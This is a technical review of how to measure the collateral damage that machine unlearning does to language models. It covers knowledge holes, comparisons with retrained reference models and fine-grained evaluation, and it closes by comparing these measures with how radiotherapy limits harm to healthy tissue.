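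SUITE applies a worst-case rule to forgetting. Peleg and colleagues test 25 facts for each subject. They ask for each fact directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking which event it belongs to) and indirectly, with 15 phrasings of each question. They count a fact as forgotten only if none of the phrasings elicits it. For retained knowledge, they use the average.

Their results for RMU show how misleading a simpler test can be. They unlearned the Challenger disaster in Llama-3.2-3B, using training data without the finer distinctions. On direct questions, the share of facts the model revealed fell from 92% to 4%, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 86% to 84%. Most papers would count that as an excellent result. But reverse questions still brought out all 25 facts about the disaster, and accuracy on the closest tier, which covers the shuttle's ordinary history, fell from 44%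 to zero. The model's output also broke down on any question containing "Challenger" with a capital letter, whatever its subject, but not when the word was in lower case. The closest tier seems to have only about 25 questions, since its scores are all multiples of 4%, so small differences between methods there mean little.

Training on SUITE's own examples helped every method except RMU. Scores still fell most on the closest tier when the researchers removed all four subjects one after another. Across five methods, the score on that tier fell from 44.0% to between 17.3% and 38.7%, while the MMLU score stayed within a point of its original 58.0%.

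Similar grammar can matter as much as a similar subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes neighbours directly connected to the target, neighbours related by context, and questions with the same sentence structure. It cites earlier work that found unlearning had the greatest effect on questions with the same structure. For example, after a model unlearns when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born, it may be worse at answering when Donald Trump was born. An evaluator who selects neighbours by subject alone would miss this loss.

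The text around a harmless question also affects the measured damage. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and marked only the MMLU answer. Zephyr-7B scored 55.9% before RMU and 29.5% after it, or 41% and 6% when corrected for guessing. The RMU model still scored 56.5% on MMLU questions by themselves. In one example, the unlearned model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

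The 29.5% score is not an estimate of everyday performance, because few people ask about plant pigments straight after a question about bioweapons. But a public-health official might well paste a biosecurity report into a chat and ask an ordinary question about it. Ling and colleagues reduced the damage by pushing activations on forget text towards nearby activations on retain text, instead of in a random direction. Their version scored 42.2% when the WMDP question came first and 56.6% without it.

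### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* looks for individual questions, called knowledge holes, that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answers badly. To count, a question must also make sense, and the forget set must not contain its answer.

The researchers gathered questions in two ways. For what they call adjacent knowledge, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. A text on making a bomb by mixing two chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then removed questions that made no sense or were answerable from the forget set. This left 161 of 200 questions for a forget set about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and 105 of 1,000 for one about hazardous biology. The biology set lost so many questions because its forget set came from research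 papers full of harmless material.

The researchers searched for failures in what they call latent knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A sensible question that produced gibberish earned the highest reward, 10 out of 10, and varied questions earned bonuses. The researchers kept only questions that had earned a 10, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the forget set. For RMU, this left 75 of 1,627 questions.

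GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 10. In the table, an answer counts as failed if it scored 1, which usually meant it was gibberish or incomplete. The first three methods combine gradient ascent or NPO with training on retained data. The researchers tested these methods on Mistral-7B with the forget set about drugs and weapons, and RMU on Zephyr-7B with the biology set.

| Method | Adjacent questions failed (%) | Latent questions failed (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
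|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 | 57.4 |

The paper's introduction puts 75.2% and 98.7% side by side, but they measure different things and come from different methods, models and forget sets. RMU's 98.7% is 74 failures among 75 questions that the researchers had kept because the model failed them. A high failure rate was therefore likely when the model was tested on them again, and the figure can't be used to estimate how common holes are. It does show that holes exist, that the failures are repeatable, and that the original model could answer the same questions well, with an average score of 7.7.

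The adjacent questions are better evidence of how often failures occur, because nobody chose them for their failures. But RMU's 45.7% is 48 failures in 105 questions, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, and it applies to questions a language model wrote from keywords, not to questions people ask. The failure rate also depends on how the unlearning was done. When the researchers repeated LLMU and let all of the model's weights change, instead of only a small set of added weights, the failure rate on the adjacent questions fell from 38.5% to about 24%.

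RMU's average score on the adjacent questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, but the new average describes hardly any of the answers. If 45.7% of them were worthless and scored 1, the rest must have averaged about 7.4, which is close to the original average. This is probably the best argument for publishing the distribution of scores.

The search also found holes far from the target. After GAKL, the model answered "How can you tell if a mushroom is edible?" by repeating the word "here". RMU's holes were closer to the target, mostly in virology, vaccines and related treatments.

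One experiment gives a rough idea of how much damage removing the last harmful answers can do. After 600 training steps with LLMU, the model gave harmful answers to two of the 50 prompts in the forget set (4%) and failed 0.6% of the adjacent questions. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers but failed 38.5% of the adjacent questions, and its conversation score on MT-Bench had fallen from 6.3 to 5.1. Whether removing those two answers justified the damage depends on what they contained. A developer who looked only at the finished model would not know that stopping earlier would have left two harmful answers but done much less damage.

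The holes were hard to repair. When the researchers retrained the LLMU model on its failed questions, one version recovered on all the adjacent questions but gave harmful answers to 90% of the forget set. Another version brought back 10% of the harmful answers. The researchers also added failed questions to the retain set and restarted the unlearning. Over three rounds, the failure rate on adjacent questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and a new search after each round found more holes.

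### Who should choose the neighbours

Once developers know which neighbours an evaluator will test, they can protect them in training. This is useful, and Xu and colleagues and Su and colleagues both recommend it for vulnerable subjects, but the same questions are then no longer a fair test. To address this, SUITE splits the questions in its closer tiers between training and testing and uses its five most distant tiers only for testing. An outside evaluator could go further and keep the test questions private. Rinberg and colleagues give another reason for some secrecy: a detailed map of weakly suppressed subjects could help an attacker get around the removal.

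Automatic selection takes little effort and is harder to manipulate, but it can produce odd matches. In Rinberg and colleagues' system, the closest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, is about an album of the same name, and the article on blood oranges ranks sixth. Crowd workers agreed with the system's ordering in 85% to 97% of cases when one article was close and the other distant, so it works well enough for broad bands of distance. The system also inherits Wikipedia's uneven and Western-centred coverage. Selection by hand avoids such odd matches, but it is slow and depends on what the selector thinks of. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the search for holes to models that handle images, relies on hand-built prompts and leaves automatic discovery to future work.

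A harder problem is that the closest neighbours may be part of the target. The closest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about turning anthrax into a weapon, which any developer removing bioweapons knowledge would want the model to forget. Rinberg and colleagues treat low accuracy near the target as a sign of successful unlearning. They are more worried that questions right next to the WMDP ones lost much less accuracy than the WMDP questions themselves, which suggests that the methods suppressed particular test questions rather than the knowledge behind them. Peleg and colleagues, by contrast, count every loss in their closest tier as damage, which they can do because they first listed the 25 facts to be forgotten. Nobody has a complete list for hazardous biology, and publishing one would be dangerous.

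No measure of distance can determine where the target ends or how valuable a neighbouring subject is. Vaccine storage and the history of smallpox may be equally close to a forget set, but a clinic depends only on knowledge of vaccine storage. It would make sense for biosecurity specialists to draw the boundary, and for people who use the adjacent knowledge, such as clinicians, teachers and laboratory staff, to say what has to survive. Both groups would need to decide before seeing any results. A developer could then use embeddings or activations to look for vulnerable subjects that neither group had thought of.

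### How much a rare failure should count

Any overall damage score is a weighted sum,

$$D = \sum_g w_g\, d_g,$$

where $d_g$ is the loss in a group of questions $g$ and $w_g$ is the weight on that group. Evaluators who pool all of MMLU's questions weight each subject by its size, which is why Zephyr-7B's virology losses almost vanished. Weights based on consequences would look very different. If a wrong answer about a drug dose does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong answer about a film, one extra dosing error in 10,000 questions matters as much as one extra film error in ten.

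A strict worst-case rule avoids choosing weights, and it is reasonable for measuring forgetting, since an attacker needs only one phrasing that works. It doesn't work for retained knowledge, because there is no limit to the questions a model ought to answer and every model, unlearned or not, fails some of them completely, so the worst case is always total failure. More workable versions report the worst-hit group, the average loss among the worst tenth of questions, or the share of questions on which performance fell by at least a given amount. The last is similar to the dose-volume histogram used in radiotherapy, which shows how much of an organ receives at least each dose.

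Evaluators also have to decide what makes a failure severe. The search for knowledge holes gave its highest reward for gibberish, which is easy for users to notice. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible and gets the word "here" repeated will look elsewhere, but a fluent wrong answer could kill them. Peleg and colleagues found that several methods replaced forgotten facts with invented ones. When asked about a well-known 2007 incident involving Britney Spears, one unlearned model said it was a leaked sex tape. The correct answer was that she had shaved her head. A test that counts only incoherent answers as severe would miss this error.

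The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate. If a model answers $n$ randomly chosen questions without a severe failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A clean result on 161 questions still allows a failure rate of nearly 2%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions. Deliberately searching for failures finds them much faster but doesn't show how often they occur. An evaluator who wants to weight rare failures therefore needs both a search and a large random sample of realistic questions.

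Apart from Dolgova and Stich, the researchers here mostly measure damage against the original model, which was trained on the forget set. Some of that model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects may have come from the forget set, and a model never trained on it would lack that knowledge too.

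## The view that the standard is a model that never learned the material

Suppose a developer removes a collection of research papers on dangerous viruses, and the model had learned how certain vaccines work only from those papers. The vaccine knowledge will be lost too, however careful the developer is. Some researchers think it is unfair to count this loss against the unlearning method, as a comparison with the original model does. They instead compare the unlearned model with a reference model, which goes through the same training without the forget set, and count as damage only what the unlearned model does worse than the reference.

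The standard fits privacy especially well. Someone who asks a company to delete their data wants the model to behave as if it had never had the data, and a retrained model does exactly that. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a formal definition that allows for chance. Retraining with a different random seed gives slightly different weights, so the reference is really a range of possible models, some likelier than others. Let $\nu(B)$ be the probability that retraining produces a model in some set $B$, and $\mu(B)$ the probability that unlearning does. The two procedures are $(\epsilon, \delta)$-close if, for every $B$,

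$$\mu(B) \le e^{\epsilon}\nu(B) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B) \le e^{\epsilon}\mu(B) + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, neither procedure is more than about 11% more likely than the other to produce any given kind of model. If both values are zero, unlearning is as good as retraining. For neural networks, the only known ways to reach zero involve retraining at least part of the system. Nobody knows the values for most of the faster methods, so researchers compare test scores instead.

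### Unavoidable and excess loss

Let $S_o$, $S_r$ and $S_u$ be the scores of the original, reference and unlearned models on some test of useful knowledge. Because $S_r$ cancels out, the total loss always splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{S_o - S_u}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(S_o - S_r)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(S_r - S_u)}_{\text{excess}}$$

In an invented example, the original model answers 80% of harmless virology questions correctly, the reference 74% and the unlearned model 65%. Of the 15 points lost, 6 would have been lost anyway by leaving out the forget set, and the unlearning method caused the other 9. A better method might avoid the 9-point loss, but there is no obvious way for it to recover the rest.

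The excess can also be negative. If the unlearned model scored 77%, it would have kept 3 points' worth of virology that the reference never learned. That would look like incomplete removal in a privacy case, but it is good news for biosecurity if what remains is harmless. The "unavoidable" loss is therefore unavoidable only if the developer leaves the data out. A method that could separate the harmless facts in a paper from the dangerous ones might beat the reference. Selective gradient masking, which steers dangerous knowledge into weights that the developer can delete, is one attempt at a cleaner separation. A developer could also reteach the lost virology from safer texts.

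Small tests make the split unreliable. With MMLU's 166 virology questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 80% and 74% can reach nine points, so an evaluator might not be able to tell the unavoidable loss from zero. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be under four points. The reference also varies from one training run to the next.

### Gradient ascent and random labels against retraining

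Dolgova and Stich define collateral forgetting relative to a model retrained without the forget set. The term covers only damage to other examples that retraining would have avoided. They then work out which examples are affected in models simple enough to analyse exactly.

One such model is linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot x$. The developer wants to delete a single training example, $(x_f, y_f)$. Gradient ascent on that example's squared error starts from the fully trained weights and takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$. For a retained example $x_q$, the expected squared error then exceeds the retrained model's by

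$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Here $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ is the overlap between the two examples' features, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data.

Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. It also shifts the prediction for $x_q$ in proportion to that error and to the overlap. The shifts form a geometric series, whose sum gives the large bracket, and squaring the error squares the overlap. Retraining contributes almost nothing, because dropping one example out of many barely moves the best-fitting weights, so nearly all of the damage in this model is excess.

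The damage also grows quickly with the number of steps. If $\lVert x_f\rVert = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a retained example with an overlap of 0.5 has an excess error of about $0.6\sigma^2$ after ten steps and $8.2\sigma^2$ after twenty, while one with no overlap has essentially none. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in a toy classifier, but they did not compare it with a retrained model.

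Random labelling, another common method, trains the model on the examples to be forgotten with their labels replaced by random ones. Dolgova and Stich analyse it for a two-class model in which a coin flip decides each deleted example's label at every step. Apart from the effect of a general shrinking of the weights, a retained example's score moves away from the score a retrained model would give only through the part of its features that a combination of the deleted examples could reproduce. If training continues long enough, every score drifts to zero on average and the model gives both classes even odds on every example, which is very different from what retraining would produce.

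Many methods also train on the retain set to repair this damage. In the same simplified setting, training on all the retained examples eventually restores agreement with the retrained model on those examples, but not in general on new inputs that share features with the deleted ones. An evaluator who tested the model only on its retain set could therefore miss excess damage that appears on new questions similar to the deleted examples.

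### Deleting half the couches

To see whether this happens in real networks, Dolgova and Stich used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used several unlearning methods to remove the influence of half of the couch training photographs from an image classifier, and retrained the same network without those photographs for comparison. In the table, influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the deleted photographs and adjusts the weights directly. The local teacher is Dolgova and Stich's own method. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

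| Method | All test photos | New couch photos | Retained couch photos | Deleted couch photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 50.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent scored 2.5 points below retraining on the whole test set and 18.6 points below it on new photographs of couches. Influence unlearning scored only 0.6 points below on the whole set but 17.6 points below on couches. Random labelling was a partial exception. It lost the most across the whole test set and nothing on new couches, but it misclassified more of the retained couches.

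Under this standard, the target for accuracy on the deleted photographs is the retrained network's score, not zero. The column for deleted photographs shows that it recognised 47.4% of them, about the same as the 49.6% it managed on other couches it had never seen, because both sets were unfamiliar to it. Gradient ascent still recognised too many of the photographs it was meant to forget (68.6%) and too few new ones (31.0%).

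Comparison with a reference doesn't by itself prevent an average from hiding local damage. Zhao and colleagues combine the gaps into a "tug-of-war" score,

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - g_{\text{forget}})(1 - g_{\text{retain}})(1 - g_{\text{test}}),$$

where each $g$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. A perfect match scores 1. Dolgova and Stich's figures give gradient ascent about 0.76, and nearly all of the penalty comes from forgetting too little. The 18.6-point loss on couches enters only through the 2.5-point gap on the whole test set. Because the gaps are absolute, the score also penalises a model for being better than the reference, which would be an odd thing to hold against a model that kept extra virology.

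The local teacher method is meant to approximate the reference model in less time. It trains a very small network on the 1,000 retained photographs most similar to the deleted ones, then uses that network's predictions for the deleted photographs as training targets in place of random labels. The small network recognised 47.9% of the deleted photographs, within a percentage point of the result from full retraining. When Dolgova and Stich trained it on randomly chosen photographs instead, it recognised 0.3%. The procedure took under four minutes, compared with 26 minutes for full retraining and about two seconds for gradient ascent.

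With the local teacher, the unlearned network still scored 6.6 points lower than the retrained network on new couches. That gap may be partly chance, since the retrained network's score on couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the five runs. The gaps for gradient ascent and influence unlearning are much too large to be due to chance.

### Whether the right answers come back

Removing material should sometimes improve a model, and comparing the result with the model before removal then understates the damage. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B, which gave the right answer for 65.8% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained it further on 3,000 passages that contained false versions of those facts, such as a wrong birthplace, and then applied unlearning methods to the passages. They didn't need to train a separate reference model,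 because the model they had started with served as the reference.

They repeated this with different amounts of unrelated but correct material mixed into the passages. In one version, the false passages lowered accuracy to 45.7%. NPO raised it to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. An evaluator who compared gradient ascent with the model just before unlearning would record a loss of 10.4 points. The unavoidable part of that loss is −20.1 points, because a model that never learned the falsehoods would have scored 20.1 points higher than the model just before unlearning. The excess loss is therefore 30.5 points, about three times what the evaluator would record.

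A test that measured only forgetting would have shown little difference between the two methods. NPO removed the planted answer on 94% of the questions that the false passages had caused the model to get wrong, and gradient ascent removed it on 88%. But NPO restored the right answer on 73% of these questions, while gradient ascent did so on only 21%, usually because it produced a new wrong answer. Gradient ascent also ruined 32% of the answers that had stayed right despite the false passages, compared with 4% for NPO.

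NPO did this without using any correct facts about these people, so the falsehoods seem to have covered up much of the original knowledge without destroying it. Recovery worked best for kinds of fact that the model had known well, such as citizenship, and often failed for others, such as causes of death. It also failed in a harsher test, in which Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three unlearning methods raised it above 32.4%.

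The choice of forget set also mattered. A method that pushes the model's predictions away from their earlier values left accuracy at 42.0% when it unlearned the full passages, but raised it to 57.7% when it unlearned passages containing only the false facts. Including material that doesn't need to be removed can evidently hinder recovery.

RESTOR shows how to apply the standard but is a poor guide to what would happen with pathogens. In RESTOR, the model learned the falsehoods late, through a small set of added weights, and the unlearning methods changed those same weights. By contrast, a model learns biology throughout its training. The dangerous parts are also true, so removing them would not uncover a better answer.

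### The cost of a reference

For the largest models, a reference model requires another full training run for each forget set a developer wants to examine. Rezaei and colleagues call retraining at that scale computationally infeasible. It would also make unlearning unnecessary, since a developer who had trained the reference model could release it instead.

Defenders of this view can reply that the reference model need not be full size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. The largest filtered model was slightly worse than its unfiltered counterpart at neighbouring biology and no worse at more distant subjects. This comparison measures unavoidable loss directly, but only at small scale. The result may not hold for larger models, because the gap in medicine itself widened as the models grew.

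Developers could also branch from a saved copy, as Rezaei and colleagues did. If they held back the hazardous material until late in training, they could continue one copy with it and one without, using a fraction of the compute needed to start again. This wouldn't help with models that have seen the material from the beginning. The local teacher takes even less compute, but Dolgova and Stich have tried it only on image classifiers. A tiny language model trained on a few neighbouring documents would probably know too little virology to be a useful stand-in.

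### Where the forget set ends

The same unlearned model can have a large or a small excess depending on what the developer decided to remove. In the invented example, the reference scored 74% on harmless virology. If the developer adds introductory virology textbooks to the forget set, a new reference might score only 68%. The unavoidable loss then doubles to 12 points, and the excess for an unlearned model that still scores 65% falls from 9 points to 3, even though the model is no more useful than before.

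Dolgova and Stich's results include a real example of this. When they deleted 90% of the couch photographs instead of half, the retrained network's accuracy on new couches fell from 49.6% to 17.8%. The gradient-ascent network's accuracy fell by about half, to 16.0%, but its excess loss relative to the retrained network shrank from 18.6 points to 1.8 because it had little accuracy left to lose. The problem showed only on the few couch photographs still in the training set, of which the retrained network classified 98.8% correctly and the gradient-ascent network 32.4%.

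Even with a fixed target, it can be hard to say what "trained without it" means. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then trained new models without those sequences. When they deleted only exact copies from the training data, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, the figure was about 1%.

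Whenever researchers traced one of the surviving sequences, they found near-copies in the data that the filter had missed. Each filter produces a reference model that, in some sense, never saw the text, but an unlearned model that matched one reference would not match the other. Evaluators who report an excess should therefore publish the rule that defined the forget set, and ideally results for narrower and broader versions of it.

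### When the reference is dangerous too

A model might work out a dangerous procedure from harmless material. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the example of a model that rebuilds security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. They argue that removing the effect of particular training examples is fairly easy, whereas a capability can arise from many pieces of knowledge, each harmless on its own. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing a model's outputs, which can reflect latent patterns in the remaining data.

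If Barez and colleagues are right, a model could perfectly match a reference model that never learned the material and still be unsafe. They argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. Liu and colleagues looked for something related and found only reconstructions from neighbouring text and simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and they tested whether it could recite text, not whether it could solve a problem, so their findings are weak reassurance about current models, which reason far better.

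This possibility makes "excess" a misleading word in some cases. Suppose the reference scores 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the developer will accept at most 30%. An acceptable method then has to remove more knowledge than the reference lacks, and some of the additional damage to virology may be unavoidable if the score is to fall by those 10 points. Blaming the method for that damage would be as unfair as judging it against the original model, which is the problem the reference was supposed to correct.

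One remedy is to set the safety limit first, then widen the forget set until the reference meets it. The reference then shows how much capability a model loses when enough data is left out to reach that level of safety, and other methods can be judged by whether they lose less. This requires training several references, so for now it is realistic only for small models. It may also fail for a skill that a model can rebuild from material nobody would think of removing, such as ordinary programming textbooks.

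### Users bear the total

A nurse who relies on the model for questions about viruses now gets correct answers to 65% of them instead of 80%. The nurse is no better off because a hypothetical model that never learned the material would have scored only 74%. Anyone deciding whether to remove the knowledge at all has to weigh the total loss of 15 points against the danger. A developer who publishes only the 9-point excess over the hypothetical model's loss leaves out part of the harm.

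The split is more useful for deciding what to do next. In the invented example, if a loss of 15 points is too much but 6 is acceptable, the developer should look for a better method. If even 6 is too much, a closer match to the reference won't help, and the developer would have to narrow the forget set, teach the missing virology from safer sources, or leave the knowledge in place and rely on other defences.

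## How radiotherapy measures harm to healthy tissue

None of these measures includes a limit on how much damage a developer may accept. Radiotherapists have used such limits for decades, because radiation that kills a tumour also injures the healthy tissue around it. They estimate the harm to each organ separately and account for how unevenly the dose is spread within it.

### Planning a treatment

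Radiation dose is the energy that tissue absorbs per kilogram. Its unit, the gray (Gy), is one joule per kilogram. A patient with a throat tumour might receive 70 Gy over seven weeks, in 35 sessions of 2 Gy. The same total dose usually injures healthy tissue more when each session delivers more of it. A total-dose limit derived from 2 Gy sessions may therefore be too high for a treatment that uses a few very large ones.

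As Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, planning starts from a CT scan. Staff outline the target and the organs at risk, which are healthy organs that the radiation could damage. A planner then chooses the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams, and software calculates the dose in every voxel, a small block of the scanned body. The planner usually has to revise the plan several times. The calculated dose to an organ also depends on how the organ is outlined. When researchers had software redraw the heart outlines of patients in a clinical trial, the mean heart dose was 3 Gy higher.

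Some healthy tissue always receives radiation. X-ray beams deposit energy all along their path through the body. Planners aim several beams to cross at the tumour, which lowers the dose along each path but spreads it over more of the body. Doctors also treat a margin of apparently healthy tissue, in case it contains cancer cells that scans can't show and to allow for the patient's movements. Destroying a cancer without harming healthy tissue is hard because many organs tolerate no more than the dose needed to destroy the cancer, and often slightly less, as Rancati, Fiorino and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Toxicity to Improve Therapeutic Ratio*. Even modern techniques mostly redistribute the dose to healthy tissue without eliminating it, according to Marks, Yorke and colleagues (2009) in *The Use of Normal Tissue Complication Probability (NTCP)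 Models in the Clinic*.

### Reading a dose-volume histogram

Suppose ten equal blocks of an organ receive 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60 Gy. The organ's dose-volume histogram (DVH) plots, for each dose, the share of the organ that receives at least that much. Here, 100% of the organ receives at least 2 Gy, 70% at least 10 Gy, 50% at least 20 Gy, 30% at least 30 Gy and 10% at least 60 Gy. With dose along the bottom and volume up the side, these points form a curve that starts at 100% and falls to zero just past 60 Gy. A lower curve is better for an organ at risk because it means less of the organ receives a given dose.

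Planners read several standard numbers from the curve. V20, the share of the organ that receives at least 20 Gy, is 50% in this example. D40%, the lowest dose found in the most heavily irradiated 40% of the organ, is 25 Gy. The mean dose is 21.7 Gy and the maximum is 60 Gy.

A limit on one of these numbers doesn't constrain the rest of the curve. If five blocks received 19 Gy and the other five 70 Gy, V20 would still be 50%, but the mean dose would more than double, to 44.5 Gy. Doctors often use V20 to judge the risk of lung inflammation, and Marks and colleagues warn that planners and planning software can easily manipulate a limit of this kind. They can lower the curve at 20 Gy just enough to meet the limit while doing too little to control it elsewhere.

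A DVH also does not show where in the organ the dose fell. The curve stays the same however the ten blocks are rearranged, so anyone who relies on it assumes that every part of the organ matters equally. Animal experiments contradict this. In mice, irradiating the base of the lung was more likely to cause inflammation than irradiating an equal volume at the top or in the middle, according to *Quantitative Analyses of Normal Tissue Effects in the Clinic (QUANTEC)* (Bentzen, Constine and colleagues, 2010). *Radiotherapy Dose-Volume Effects on Salivary Gland Function* (Deasy, Moiseenko and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result in rats for the parotid glands, the large salivary glands in front of the ears. Irradiating the half of the gland nearer the head destroyed more function than irradiating the other half. This is probably because saliva from the other half has to flow through the half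 nearer the head.

Most DVHs also come from a single scan taken before treatment. Parotid glands shrink during treatment, and their outer edges move inwards by about a millimetre a week, so the dose they receive can differ from the planned dose.

### Turning an uneven dose into one number

If one plan gives a high dose to a small part of an organ and another gives a moderate dose to most of it, their DVH curves cross, and it isn't obvious which plan is safer. The generalised equivalent uniform dose (gEUD) reduces each curve to a single number, the uniform dose that should cause the same rate of complications:

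$$\text{gEUD} = \left(\sum_i v_i D_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of the organ that receives dose $D_i$, and the exponent $a$ determines how much the most heavily irradiated parts count. With $a = 1$, the formula gives the mean dose. With $a = 8$, doubling the dose to a part multiplies its contribution to the sum by 256, so the highest doses dominate. As $a$ grows without limit, the gEUD approaches the maximum dose.

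Suppose a quarter of an organ receives 60 Gy and the rest receives none. The mean dose is 15 Gy. The gEUD is

$$\left(0.25 \times 60^a\right)^{1/a} = 60 \times 0.25^{1/a},$$

which is 15 Gy when $a = 1$ and about 50.5 Gy when $a = 8$.

The right exponent depends on how the organ's parts work together. *Including Volume Effects in Biological Treatment Plan Optimization for Carbon Ion Therapy* (Battestini, Schwarz and colleagues, 2022) compares the two extremes to a rope, which holds as long as enough of its threads are intact, and a chain, which fails when a single link breaks. The lungs, liver and kidneys behave like the rope because their small units work in parallel. Such an organ can lose a part completely and still function, so the mean dose is a reasonable guide and $a$ is near 1. For serial complications, which behave like the chain, a small heavily irradiated spot can be enough to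 cause the injury, so $a$ is large. Marks and colleagues give a value equivalent to $a \approx 10$ for late bleeding from the rectum.

These are simplifications, and most complications fall between them. Two complications of the same organ can also require different exponents, so an exponent fitted to rectal bleeding may be wrong for incontinence.

### From dose to probability

The normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) is the chance that a given dose causes a defined injury to healthy tissue. The most widely used way to estimate it is the Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model:

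$$\text{NTCP} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gEUD} - TD_{50}}{m\,TD_{50}}\right)$$

$TD_{50}$ is the uniform dose that would injure half of patients, and $m$ sets how gradually the risk rises around that dose. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability.

With illustrative values of 50 Gy for $TD_{50}$ and 0.15 for $m$, the bottom of the fraction is 7.5 Gy. For the organ with 60 Gy to one quarter and $a = 8$, the fraction is about 0.06 and the predicted risk is 52%. For a uniform 15 Gy, which is the same mean dose, the fraction is −4.67 and the predicted risk is less than two in a million. The next table shows how the prediction for the uneven dose changes when only the exponent varies.

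| Exponent $a$ | gEUD (Gy) | Predicted risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 42.4 | 16 |
| 8 | 50.5 | 52 |
| 20 | 56.0 | 79 |

In practice, researchers fit the exponent, $TD_{50}$ and $m$ to the same patients, so they wouldn't change one without the others. But the table shows why a wrong exponent matters more for an uneven dose than for a uniform one, whose gEUD is the same whatever the exponent.

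The exponent also affects which change to a plan helps more. With $a = 8$, halving the irradiated volume lowers the risk from 52% to 31%, while reducing the dose from 60 to 50 Gy instead lowers it to 14%. With $a = 1$, halving the volume would halve the gEUD, while the dose reduction would lower it by only a sixth.

The parameter $m$ partly reflects how much patients differ in their sensitivity to radiation. If all patients were equally sensitive, the risk would rise steeply around a single dose. In a mixed group, some patients are injured at low doses and others are unharmed at high ones, so the curve is flatter and $m$ is larger. A prediction of 52% is therefore the expected rate of the injury among patients like those whose data were used to fit the model, and it can't be used to tell which of them will have it.

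### Where the limits came from

Emami, Lyman and colleagues (1991), in *Tolerance of Normal Tissue to Therapeutic Irradiation*, published the first widely used set of limits for irradiating part of an organ. In their abstract, they called existing knowledge "less than adequate". Emami (2013) recalls in *Tolerance of Normal Tissue to Therapeutic Radiation* that their literature search showed much of the data they needed did not exist, so they relied on the experience of eight clinicians. For each organ, they estimated the dose that would cause a particular severe complication in a given share of patients within five years if a third, two thirds or all of the organ received it. Hospitals did not yet use DVHs routinely.

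Other researchers soon turned these estimates, which were expert opinion, into what became the standard model of complication risk. If a share $v$ of an organ receives dose $D$ and the rest none, the gEUD is $v^{1/a}D$, so the dose that carries a given risk rises in proportion to $v^{-1/a}$ as the irradiated share shrinks. Emami and colleagues put the dose with a 5% risk at 50 Gy for the whole brainstem and 60 Gy for a third of it, which implies that $3^{1/a} = 60/50$, so $a$ is about 6. Burman and colleagues similarly fitted the model's three parameters to the 1991 estimates, and Kutcher and colleagues supplied a formula for applying it to any DVH.

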